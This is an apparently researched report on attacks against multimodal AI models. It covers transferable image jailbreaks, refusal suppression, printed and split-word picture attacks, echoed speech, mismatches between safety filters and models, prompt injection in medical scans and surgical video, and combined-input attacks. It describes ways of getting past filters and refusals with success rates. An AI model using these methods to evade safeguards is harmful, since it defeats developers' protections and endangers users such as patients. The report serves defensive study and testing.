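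An attacker who has a model's weights may not need an optimised image or text prompt, because he can suppress much of the model's tendency to refuse directly. Rando and colleagues did this by finding the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and subtracting it while the model ran, with a success rate of 81.3%. Optimised images are more useful to him if they also work on closed models, and more useful to a third party who wants to attack someone else's copy of an open model.

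### The dispute over transfer

Qi and colleagues did report that attack pictures transferred between models. Pictures optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic replies from InstructBLIP, which also uses the language model Vicuna, from 34.2% to 57.5%. On LLaVA the share rose from 9.2% to 17.9%, far below the 52.3% reached with pictures optimised on LLaVA itself. For each pair of models, they reported the result for the most effective of several pictures.

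Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found very little transfer of image jailbreaks among more than 40 open models. They used a stricter test, counting a reply only if Claude 3 Opus judged it both harmful and useful to the person asking. An image always jailbroke the model they had optimised it on, whether or not that model's language component had received safety training. It did not transfer to other models, including those with the same image encoder or language model.

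Optimising one picture against eight models at once took about as many steps as optimising it against one. The picture jailbroke all eight models but none outside the group. Rando and colleagues also found that their pictures didn't transfer between models.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks partly transferred between nearly identical models. Four of their models started from identical parts and differed only in the amount of training data. A picture optimised on one raised the judge's score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training weakened the effect. A picture optimised on a model after one pass through its training data scored only about 40% on the version after three passes, compared with 30% without an attack.

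Images made to attack eight near-copies of a target model transferred strongly to the target, except in one case where the target's projector had first been trained in a separate stage, without the language model. The image had no effect on that target. The researchers take this as a strong sign that transfer depends on how the projector passes image information to the language model.

They also offer an explanation based on input size. By their rough count, there are $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, while GCG chooses among at most about $10^{100}$ texts. With so much freedom, the optimiser may quickly find a picture that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight, and of no others. If so, a large input space makes it easier to attack a model the attacker has a copy of, but harder to attack other models with the same picture. This remains a conjecture,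 but it would explain why eight models were no harder to jailbreak than one.

The two teams disagree less than it seems. A picture can make a second model somewhat more toxic without getting it to answer a forbidden request usefully, and Schaeffer and colleagues say the 2023 results show only the increase in toxicity. They also say they are not ruling out transferable image jailbreaks.

### Transfer to commercial models since 2025

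*Seeing No Evil* (2026) optimised pictures on Qwen-VL, an open model, and tested them on three commercial models from 2024. Averaged over four collections of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 17.0% on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An earlier image attack had rates of 10.0%, 5.9% and 11.6% on the same models. The rate for Gemini ranged from 11.4% to 58.7% across the collections, so using different collections could change the averages a lot. The successes may also include requests that a model would have answered with an ordinary picture attached.

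Some image attacks have goals other than jailbreaking. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) used three publicly available image encoders to build pictures that make a model misdescribe what they show. Claude 3.5 misdescribed them 67% of the time but gave the attacker's chosen description only 26% of the time, compared with 52% and 7% for an older method. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) used an open Qwen model to build pictures that make a model write needlessly long answers, which raises the cost for whoever pays for the computation. In a test with 50 of these pictures, GPT-4o wrote 22.7% more words than it did under an earlier attack of this kind, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 30.6% more.

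Images optimised to attack some models can also affect others whose weights the attacker has never seen, though less reliably. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) describes direct transfer as less effective against commercial models, so its reported results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 come from a stronger version of the attack that uses several source models at once.

Newer models may be harder to attack. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), two GPT-5 models resisted altered pairs of pictures and text better than two GPT-4.1 models did. All four are small models from one developer, and the attacks aim to disrupt a model's judgement of whether a picture and a text match, which is very different from a jailbreak.

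An attacker who can keep trying different attacks doesn't need one that works on every model. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested nine open-weight and six closed-weight models against a fixed set of multimodal attacks, not all of them based on optimised pixels. One attack was the most effective on almost every model, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were highly robust to it. Those two were particularly vulnerable to a different attack, which was less effective on the open-weight models. A developer who tests only the attack that works best on other models could miss one that works on theirs.

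### Sound

The method carries over to sound in principle, and Jain and colleagues warn that an audio encoder can inherit weaknesses from the audio models it came from. Small changes to a waveform could fool speech and sound classifiers years before language models accepted recordings. But few of the studies in their survey involve audio, and success rates for images can't replace the missing data, because an audio encoder is trained differently and processes a different kind of signal.

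System design matters more for sound than for images, because many services still transcribe speech first. An attacker can use gradients to change the speech recogniser's transcript, but the language model receives only the resulting words. To jailbreak it, the attacker needs a transcript that would also have worked as typed text, and finding one still requires a slow search through words. If the model takes in sound directly, the attacker can instead use gradients to adjust the waveform towards the desired answer. On this reasoning, replacing a transcription pipeline with a direct speech model makes optimised attacks easier, even if the two behave alike on ordinary speech.

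A third party who plays a sound in a room must also overcome echoes, distance and other voices, which change the sound before it reaches the model. NVIDIA similarly expected lighting and placement to defeat a printed sticker. A jailbreaker who uploads a file avoids these problems.

### Attached encoders and joint training

Anwar and colleagues left open whether joint training is safer than attaching an encoder. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls attached encoders and early fusion the two mainstream designs, so an answer would help most developers.

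The main argument against attached encoders is that many of them are public. The attack in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) needed access only to the image encoder, not the language model behind it, and succeeded on several models of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a shared encoder didn't help their pictures transfer, but they optimised each picture for the language model's final reply, which depends on everything after the encoder. An attack built on the encoder alone doesn't rely on those later parts in the same way. Training the encoder further after attaching it, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron, makes it differ from the public copy, which might weaken this kind of attack.

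Joint training appeared to offer some protection because of how Chameleon processes images. Its tokenizer turns a picture into 1,024 vectors, then swaps each one for the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes. Rando and colleagues had to replace this second step. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the gradient is zero, but a slightly larger change can switch it to another code. Attacking the picture therefore becomes a search through separate options, as with text.

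The researchers got around this with a small network that smoothly approximates the tokenizer. They tried two versions. The first passed the language model vectors that need not match any real code. Its images succeeded on 70.0% of requests while the network stood in for the tokenizer, but on none once the real tokenizer was restored. The second predicted which code the tokenizer would choose, and its images still succeeded 47.5% of the time with the real tokenizer, so the tokenizer made the attack harder but did not reliably prevent it.

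The protection also comes from rounding images to codes, which is separate from joint training. A developer could round the output of an attached encoder, or train a model jointly on images without rounding them. Rando and colleagues tested only Chameleon models, so their results can't isolate the effect of joint training. To measure it, researchers would have to build both designs with the same data and safety training, each with and without rounding, and attack every version with a method designed for it.

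## Do safeguards built for text work on images, speech and video?

Safeguards built for text work only partly on images, speech and video. Some models refuse a typed request but answer the same request when it is shown or spoken, and the size of this gap varies widely by model and subject. An attacker may be able to exploit it with just printed words or a synthetic voice, without optimising an image's pixels.

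Many services have two safeguards against forbidden requests. The developer trains the model to refuse them, and a separate filter program screens what users send. An attack succeeds only if it gets past the filter and the model answers it. Suppose the filter stops 90% of typed forbidden requests and the model refuses 95% of the rest, so that 0.5% succeed. If the filter stops only 20% of the same requests when users send them as pictures, and the model refuses 70% of the rest, 24% succeed.

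A tester outside the company sees only the 0.5% and 24% figures, which don't show how much each safeguard contributed. The developer needs to know this because each safeguard needs a different repair. A model that answers forbidden requests contained in pictures needs more training. A filter may work perfectly on the data it inspects and still fail because the model receives different data.

### Requests that models refuse only in text

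*Beyond Text*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses 190 typed requests. Sixty cover general harms such as crime and hate speech, 100 cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and 30 cover child sexual exploitation. The researchers made three pictures and six recordings from each request, which gave 1,900 prompts including the typed originals.

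The researchers tested the pictures on Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o. One version showed the request as a printed list, another split its key words across several small pictures, and the third moved only the objectionable phrase into the picture. They tested the recordings on GPT-4o Audio Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A synthetic voice read each request, and some versions had changes such as an echo or a different pitch. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to classify each reply as appropriate or not.

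The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests, which the paper also calls technical, produced the largest gaps:

| Form of the technical request | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Printed list in a picture | Llama 4 | 75% |
| Key words split across pictures | Llama 4 | 85–89% |
| Most effective picture version | GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o | 17–24% |
| Plain speech | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% |
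| Plain speech | GPT-4o Audio Preview | 25% |
| Speech with an echo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% |
| Speech with an echo | GPT-4o Audio Preview | 74% |

The paper's main claim is that models with almost perfect safety on typed requests fail more than 75% of the time on altered inputs. For pictures, this is true only of the Llama 4 models on technical requests. The paper also claims that splitting the key words succeeds more than 70% of the time on every model, but its own figures for GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o contradict this. On general harms, the split-word pictures succeeded at most 40.8% of the time, and most kinds of altered speech succeeded less than 10% of the time.

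These rates count inappropriate replies, whether or not the information in them was correct. The judge counted 305 of Llama 4 Scout's 760 replies as successes for the attacker, and 155 of those gave instructions along with a warning. The samples are also small. With 100 technical requests, a measured rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 34%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 63.3% on exploitation requests, when the speaking speed was changed, is 19 requests out of 30.

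A larger problem with the evidence for speech is that the researchers report typed baselines for the four models that received pictures but not for the three that received recordings. The rise from 0% to 74% quoted earlier therefore compares GPT-4o on typed requests with GPT-4o Audio Preview on speech with an echo. If the audio model would have answered 10 of the 100 technical requests in typed form, speaking them plainly raised the rate by 15 percentage points, not 25.

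A similar problem affects the earlier claim that Llama 4 is weak against images and robust against audio while Gemini is the reverse. The paper's lists of tested models include no audio test of Llama 4 and no image test of Gemini.

### Why a refusal might not carry over

*Beyond Text* attributes the weakness of safeguards on non-text inputs to safety training that concentrates on text. In this training, a developer shows the model harmful requests and rewards it for refusing them. If nearly all of these requests are typed, the model may learn to react to features that only typed requests have. It would then refuse the same request less reliably in a form that was rare in training.

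The results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. The researchers tested the models from outside, so they couldn't compare the failures with what each developer's safety training covered. The explanation also has to account for the subject of the request, since the same models resisted spoken requests about general harms much better than technical ones. Perhaps their safety training covered general harms more thoroughly in every modality.

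The other proposed cause is a shift in the model's internal representations. Li and colleagues explain that multimodal models map every input into a shared space, often anchored to text, and that a poor mapping can distort an input's meaning. They give the example of an accidental error in which a medical scan's features end up near the wrong clinical concept. Similar distortion could make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request.

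In a simplified version, let $h$ be the vector that represents a typed request inside the model, and let $w$ be the direction associated with refusing. (Rando and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in Chameleon and subtracted it.) The model refuses when

$$w \cdot h > b$$

where $b$ is a threshold. The same request in a picture produces a slightly different vector, $h + s$, and the model then refuses only if

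$$w \cdot h + w \cdot s > b$$

Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and the typed request scores 1.3, so the model refuses it. If the shift contributes −0.5, the picture scores 0.8 and the model answers. The model can still understand the picture, because a shift that lowers the refusal score may leave the representation of the topic almost intact. Real models probably don't use one fixed threshold, but the example shows how a model could understand a request in a picture and still fail to refuse it.

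The two explanations are compatible, since training on typed requests would set the threshold to suit the vectors that typed requests produce. To partly separate them, researchers could measure the average shift between typed harmless requests and harmless requests in pictures, then subtract it while the model processes a harmful picture. If refusals returned without further training, the shift would be a large part of the cause. If they didn't, missing training examples would be the more likely explanation, though the shift for harmful requests might also differ from the average.

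Some of the gap may come from changes in wording. The printed-list attack rephrases the request as a list and adds a harmless typed instruction, so the model may treat the task as filling in a document. To measure the effect of the picture alone, a tester would also have to try the same list and instruction as typed text. Plain speech avoids this problem because the synthetic voice reads out the original words.

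The effect of adding an echo is harder to explain. GPT-4o Audio Preview answered 25% of the technical requests in plain speech and 74% with an echo. Both versions are audio, so a lack of audio in safety training can't by itself explain the difference. The researchers infer that the safeguards match acoustic patterns instead of responding to meaning. But they used the developers' online services, where a separate filter may have blocked some of the plain recordings. If the filter relied on a transcript, the echo could have made the transcript inaccurate while leaving the request clear enough for the model.

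### When the filter inspects something different

A service may prepare two versions of each upload, one for the filter and one for the model. If a forbidden request appears only in the model's version, the attack will get through even if the filter makes no mistakes about the version it receives.

*Beyond Text* reports that the printed-list attack succeeded 36% of the time on GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model with image input, which had a detector that looked for text in pictures. Splitting the key words across several pictures raised the rate to 70%, because the detector could not recognise the fragments but the model could still put them back together. GPT-4V is long out of date, but any service that filters only recognised text could have the same weakness.

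**Resizing** can create a mismatch between the image a filter examines and the one the model receives, even without any text recognition. A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has to shrink to less than a third of its width to fit the standard Claude limit described earlier. Letters 12 pixels high end up less than 4 pixels high, so a filter that examines the full-size photograph may read words that the model can't, which only causes false alarms. It is more dangerous when words become visible only after the picture shrinks. Some resizing methods compute each pixel of the small picture from only a few pixels of the large one, and an attacker who knows the method can arrange those few pixels to produce this effect.

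**Transcription** can omit or change speech that the model receives directly as sound, so a filter that reads only the transcript may miss it. The recogniser may leave out a quiet second voice or get a distorted word wrong that the model interprets correctly. The recogniser and the model may also receive different audio. For example, if the service mixes a stereo recording into one channel for the model but transcribes only the left channel for the filter, the filter will miss a sentence on the right channel. A pipeline that transcribes speech first doesn't have this problem as long as the filter and the language model read the same transcript.

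**Document parsing** can miss text that is visible on the page or pick up text that isn't. Anthropic's service converts PDF pages into images for Claude. A filter that extracted only a PDF's stored text would find nothing on a scanned page, even if the scan showed a full page of instructions. It would also find white text on a white background, which the page image doesn't show.

With **video**, a service may also pass only some frames to the model, and its filter may check different ones. Suppose the model receives every second frame and the filter checks one frame in ten, chosen independently. If an attacker marks a single frame, it has a 50% chance of reaching the model and a 90% chance of being missed by the filter, so it reaches the model unchecked in 45% of cases. If the filter checked every frame the model received, this figure would be zero.

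Mismatches between the filter and the model also occur in text-only systems. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that attackers can get past a filter by changing formatting, scripts or Unicode characters while keeping the meaning. They conclude that matching words is fragile on its own and recommend combining several measures, including converting text to a standard form and detecting its meaning. Adding images, speech or video gives developers more conversion steps to keep consistent between the filter and the model.

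Some filters can examine the picture itself. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI uses a multimodal safety model that checks all the text and images going into the image generator. Such a filter doesn't depend on text recognition, so splitting words across pictures shouldn't be enough to hide them. The filter can still interpret a picture differently from the main model if the two receive it at different sizes, or if the filter is worse at interpreting images.

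To find out which safeguard failed, a developer can save the exact data that the filter and the model each received. If the forbidden request is missing from the filter's copy, the conversion is at fault. If the request is there, the filter failed to detect it. In both cases the model answered a request it should have refused, so its training needs attention as well.

### Instructions printed on medical images

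A planted instruction, like the one on the noticeboard, can also pass a filter because it contains nothing forbidden. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions as black-box attacks in ordinary writing. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions, three each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue under a microscope. They asked four models from 2024 to describe the images, and planted an instruction to report the organ as healthy.

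A physician checked whether each reply mentioned the lesion. Across the 594 attacks, every model missed far more lesions than it did without the instruction:

| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The researchers define the attack success rate as the increase in missed lesions, because the models missed many even without an attack. By this measure, the attack was most successful on GPT-4o, at 67%. Reka Core missed slightly more lesions under attack, but it also missed many more without one.

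The researchers placed the instruction in the typed prompt, on the image itself or on an image sent just beforehand. The typed and printed instructions were harmful in almost all cases, although less so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions on the earlier image worked less well overall. So the images do not seem to have bypassed a safeguard that would have stopped the typed version. They mattered because they gave outsiders a way to insert instructions, as the museum app's photo button did. For example, a hospital often receives scans from an outside radiologist, and someone could alter them before they arrive.

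The instruction is hard for people to notice when it is printed in small letters or in dark grey on black. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed these versions about as often as the conspicuous one. With the dark grey text, the share of lesions missed fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus missed more than 14% of lesions with no instruction at all, which suggests that it mostly failed to read the faint text and that rates from so few images are noisy.

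Clusmann and colleagues then tried two defences. They added a reminder to follow the highest ethical standards, and they had a second copy of the model look for malicious content in the image and correct the first answer. Neither defence worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the reminder reduced successful injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second defence had an obvious weakness, since the second copy saw the same planted instruction as the first.

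The comparison excluded Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards stopped it from interpreting radiology images. That prevents this attack but also the doctor's intended use. A better safeguard would let the model describe the tumour and ignore the instruction. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't directly teach it to do this.

### Instructions in surgical video

A newer study extends this work to video. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 clips. The models had to answer questions such as whether a polyp was visible or whether the surgeon had left a piece of gauze behind. The researchers added false statements to the typed prompt or displayed them in the video, either briefly or throughout the clip. The table gives the share of correct answers:

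| Model | No attack | False typed text | Shown early in the clip, briefly | Shown throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

Text displayed throughout the clip did about as much damage as typed text, differing by at most five percentage points for any model. Even a brief display had a large effect on Qwen, so a filter that checks only some frames could miss a damaging attack.

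The false statements lowered accuracy both when they denied bleeding and when they claimed it. On ten clips with visible bleeding, a message saying there was none lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. On ten clips without bleeding, a message saying there was some lowered Gemini's accuracy from 90% to 67% and Qwen's from 70% to 3%. Messages disguised as device information or printed in small red text usually had less effect, although o4-mini-high was as vulnerable to the fake device information as to the conspicuous message.

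The researchers also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict. The false message corrupted these assessments as well as the verdict. Reasoning step by step raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally warned that the text in the video didn't match the scene, which is closer to what a surgeon would need.

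The study measured wrong answers to legitimate questions, so it doesn't show whether a model that refuses a typed forbidden request would answer it if it appeared in a video. The models in these two medical studies could only give a wrong description, but a model with tools might also act on the planted instruction.

### Evidence that text safety training carries over

In a pipeline that transcribes speech first, safety training carries over almost automatically, because a correctly transcribed request looks the same as a typed one. Some models that take in sound directly may behave much like such a pipeline. Ultravox did in Billa's tests, but those tests didn't include forbidden requests.

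*Beyond Text* also found safeguards that held. Plain recordings almost never succeeded in most categories, with technical requests the main exception. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V refused most of the technical requests in pictures that Llama 4 answered. The researchers caution that the refusals may reflect either real robustness or a tendency to refuse too much, so a fair comparison would also need harmless requests in the same format. In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, described earlier, attacks succeeded less often when the harmful intent was in the picture than when it was in the words.

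None of these results proves that training on text produced the refusals, because the developers may also have included harmful pictures and recordings in their safety training. Researchers could test this directly by giving one copy of a multimodal model safety training on text alone, giving another copy none, and sending both the same requests as typed text, as text in an image, and as speech. If the trained copy refused more of the image and speech requests than the untrained copy, the text training would have carried over. The gap between the trained copy's refusal rates for typed requests and for the other two formats would show how incomplete the carryover was.

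### Per-modality results in recent system cards

A developer's system card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, could settle much of this if it reported refusals by modality. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, comes close for images. It gives the share of replies that were not unsafe in a test with combined text and images, and in a separate test built from difficult ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, three subjects appear in both tests:

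| Subject | Difficult conversations | Requests with images |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Extremism | 90.6% | 95.0% |
| Self-harm | 93.4% | 92.3% |

The figures in the last column are high enough to suggest that safeguards don't often fail just because a picture is present. But the two tests use different requests, and OpenAI built the conversations around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the table can't show how much a picture changes the response to a particular request. The figures also come from the model at its lowest reasoning setting and without the filters OpenAI uses in production, so they don't measure mismatches between filter and model.

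These tests cover forbidden requests but not the strongest image attacks, so a model could pass them and still fail when someone splits the key words across several pictures. Image results also don't improve steadily with each release. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model, on self-harm with images (92.3% against 87.1%) but lower on extremism (95.0% against 98.9%). OpenAI found no statistically significant difference on the image tests between Sol and the model it replaced.

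OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra's image results as generally better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, with a statistically insignificant decline on hate. It also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better. OpenAI describes the fixed set of jailbreaks by subject (biology, violence and cybersecurity) and by the program that wrote them, but not by modality, so a customer can't tell from this description whether the improvement extends to jailbreaks in images.

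OpenAI's August document covers images in its safety section but gives no test results for audio or video requests. This omission makes sense for Astra, which accepts only text and images, according to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*. A voice service built on Astra would need a speech recogniser or another audio model, which would need separate tests.

The other large developers divide their results differently. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares single-turn with multi-turn conversations, and its own app with direct access to the model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of attaching an image. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one card for Gemini 4 Argon and separate cards for the company's audio models. Comparing refusal rates across these cards would mix differences between models with differences between modalities. To measure the gap between modalities,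 a developer would have to send one model the same requests in every modality it accepts.

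## Do combined modalities create new weaknesses or provide a cross-check?

Combining modalities can both create new weaknesses and provide a cross-check. Some attacks work only because a model combines two inputs that each look harmless alone. But a second input can also expose tampering with the first if both describe the same thing, the attacker controls only one, and the system compares them. Engineers design self-driving cars to meet these conditions as far as they can, while a general assistant usually fails to meet at least one.

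### Harmless parts that are harmful together

A filter that checks images and text separately can miss a request that is harmful only when the two are combined. For example, a museum visitor might photograph an alarm panel and ask an assistant, "How do I switch this off?" The photograph and the question are each harmless alone, but together they amount to a request for help disabling a burglar alarm.

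Some safety benchmarks include requests that are dangerous only when the text and image are combined. HoliSafe sorts unsafe requests by whether the danger is in the text, the image, both, or only the combination, according to *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). A filter that checks one input at a time could in principle catch all but the last group. *UniSAFE* (2026) tests a more deliberate version of that last group, in which the image contains part of a harmful instruction and the typed text contains the rest.

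A possible cause is that models attend too little to the part of the picture that makes the request dangerous. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) examined the printed-list attack that *Beyond Text* also tested. The researchers made matching pictures with harmless lists and kept the typed text the same. The model used the words in the picture so little that its internal representations of the harmful and harmless versions were hard to tell apart. Adding a general safety reminder to the prompt didn't fix this, but rewriting the question to take account of the picture separated the representations.

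An attacker who can tamper with training data can also create a combined weakness deliberately. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 attack that planted one trigger in images and another in text. Each looked harmless alone, but the model misbehaved when they appeared together. A tester who tried suspicious images and texts separately could miss the attack.

A user trying to jailbreak a model can split a request between an image and text and supply both parts. An attacker who pins a sheet to a noticeboard controls only the image, so a split request works only if a traveller who photographs the sheet happens to ask a question that supplies the other part. An attacker who makes a video can supply both parts because he controls the pictures and the soundtrack.

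A user can divide a request within a single modality, for example by spreading it over several typed messages. *Beyond Text* split key words across several pictures. The underlying weakness is that the system fails to judge the request as a whole. Extra modalities make this failure more likely if the developer gives each one its own filter, because then no filter receives the whole request.

### Did the combination cause the failure?

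To show that a failure comes from combining inputs, a tester has to rule out that one input alone was enough. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports that text alone was enough on the benchmark MOSSBench. The researchers paired the same photographs with harmless and harmful prompts, then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish the harmful cases from the harmless ones. When a blank grey image replaced each photograph, the probe still ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 96% to 98% of the time.

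Their remedy is to cross two scenes with two requests. In a museum version, the scenes would be a light switch and an alarm panel, and the requests "What is this?" and "How do I switch this off?" Only one of the four combinations is unsafe:

| | "What is this?" | "How do I switch this off?" |
|---|---|---|
| Light switch | Safe | Safe |
| Alarm panel | Safe | Unsafe |

A rule that uses only the text can't distinguish the two cells on the right, and a rule that uses only the image can't distinguish the two cells at the bottom. Neither rule can rank the unsafe case first in more than half of such groups, so a model that does much better must be using both inputs.

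*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of dangers in daily life, includes a similar check. The text in each case does not include the information in the image. Removing the images from a set of 400 cases made models do worse, especially on the unsafe cases. Replacing the images with written captions brought no improvement for two models and a gain of only about 4.75% for a third, because captions tended to leave out the small details that made a scene dangerous. A filter that reads captions instead of pictures could miss the same details.

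Those two benchmarks measure whether models recognise danger. *Align is not Enough* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared jailbreaks that optimised pictures, text or both together. It tested open models that are now old, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply fulfilled the harmful request. The researchers optimised all three attacks against LLaVA-7B, where the combined attack succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 75% for text and 46% for pictures. The same attacks on the larger LLaVA-13B succeeded 46% of the time for the combination, 10% for text and 24% for pictures.

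The 80% result on LLaVA-7B doesn't require any interaction between the modalities. An attacker who tried the text alone and then the picture alone would succeed on between 75% and 100% of the requests, depending on how many requests both attacks succeed on.

On LLaVA-13B, trying the image-only and text-only attacks in turn could succeed on at most 10% + 24% = 34% of the requests, assuming that all the attacks were tested on the same requests. The combined attack beat that maximum by 12 percentage points. The gain may have come from combining the modalities, but the combined attack also used a different search method, designed partly to improve transfer. In a simpler test, the researchers paired images and texts from existing attacks. These pairs also transferred better than either part alone, though still not well.

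### Fifteen combinations, fewer weaknesses

A model that accepts text, images, audio and video can receive them in

$$2^4 - 1 = 15$$

combinations: four single modalities, six pairs, four sets of three and one set of all four. A fifth modality would bring the total to 31. The list is useful for planning tests, but its length exaggerates the number of distinct weaknesses.

Text appears in eight of the 15 combinations. A model that answers a forbidden request in plain text may well also answer it with an irrelevant picture or recording attached, so a tester who tried every combination could count one weakness as eight successes. A better count includes only minimal combinations, those for which no smaller selection of the same inputs would work. For a given attack goal, no minimal combination can contain another, so at most six of the 15 can be minimal. This maximum occurs when every pair works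 and no single modality does.

Even six minimal pairs might share one cause that one repair could fix, such as a filter that checks each input separately. The modalities also overlap, since a video contains pictures and usually sound. A model that misses an instruction split between a picture and a recording may well miss one split between a video's frames and its soundtrack.

### When inputs contradict each other

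The museum's notice gives its closing time as five, but someone in the background of the traveller's voice clip says eight. Neither statement is forbidden or looks like an instruction, but the model's answer will be wrong if it is based on the false one.

*Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) tested four models on conflicts between pictures and text. All four did well with either input alone and when the two agreed, but contradictory text changed their answers substantially. The researchers then blurred the pictures step by step for one model, Qwen3. Its accuracy fell gradually when it had only the picture, but when the text contradicted the picture, it switched abruptly from following the picture to following the text. An attacker who controls the text may therefore benefit when the picture is of poor quality.

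Models often give text too much weight. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on multimodal models, says that attacks exploit the dominance of some modalities over others, such as text over images. The preference might have little to do with modality, since a second text can also mislead a model. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) tests whether modality matters by comparing conflicts between sound and text with conflicts between two texts, using the same cues about which source is reliable.

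The preference for text isn't consistent, however. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the modality a model relied on varied unpredictably with the order of the inputs, the dataset and the model family. When the researchers supplied a passage either as text or as a picture of that text, models tended to favour the picture. A developer who tells a model to prioritise the image over the text, or the reverse, would need to test whether it does so consistently.

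Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally pointed out such a conflict in the surgical videos described earlier. *Tri-PvP* (2026) measures how often models point out conflicts between an image, a sound and a text, for instance over whether an instrument is a piano, a flute or a clarinet. It separately scores answers that mention the disagreement, list all three reports without choosing, or express uncertainty about which source to trust. Any of these would be more useful to the traveller than a confident "eight", because she could then check the time herself.

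### Two sensors that have to agree

Self-driving cars commonly combine a camera with lidar. According to *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), engineers expect this to improve security because, if an attacker can reach only one sensor, there is always a way to combine the two that gives the right answer by relying on the other.

How much protection a car gets depends on the rule for combining them. Consider an attacker who wants a car to brake for an obstacle that doesn't exist. He fools the camera in 10% of attempts and the lidar in 20%, and the two outcomes are independent. A car that brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle will brake in

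$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 2\%$$

of attempts. A car that brakes when either sensor reports one will do so in

$$1 - (1-0.10)(1-0.20) = 28\%$$

of attempts. Requiring agreement makes the attack five times less likely to succeed than it would be against the camera alone. Acting on either report makes the car easier to fool than it would be with just one of the sensors.

These figures swap places when the attacker wants to hide a real obstacle. If his success rates are the same as before, the car that needs both reports now fails to brake 28% of the time, because it's enough for one sensor to miss the obstacle. The car that brakes for either report fails only 2% of the time. With two sensors and one of these rules, a developer has to choose which attack to guard against. A third independent sensor, which the attacker also fools 20% of the time, would allow a majority vote:

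| Rule for braking | Brakes for a false obstacle | Misses a real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two sensors report an obstacle | 2% | 28% |
| Either of two sensors reports an obstacle | 28% | 2% |
| At least two of three sensors report an obstacle | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The benefit of agreement depends on the independence of the two sensors. In general, the chance of fooling both the camera ($C$) and the lidar ($L$) is

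$$P(C \text{ and } L) = P(C)\,P(L \mid C)$$

where $P(L \mid C)$ is the chance that the lidar is wrong when the camera is. If the attacker finds a method that always fools the lidar whenever it fools the camera, $P(L \mid C)$ rises from 20% to 100%. He then succeeds 10% of the time, exactly as he would against the camera alone. He can do better still by optimising the attack against both sensors together, since the 10% and 20% were the rates for attacks that ignored the other sensor.

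### One object, two sensors

Cao and colleagues built such an attack in 2021. Existing methods each worked against only one type of sensor. A sticker changes what a camera records but barely affects lidar, and researchers had shown that lasers could fool lidar-based detection but not camera-based detection. An object's shape affects both sensors, so the team used optimisation to reshape ordinary objects, including a traffic cone, until the driving software no longer detected them.

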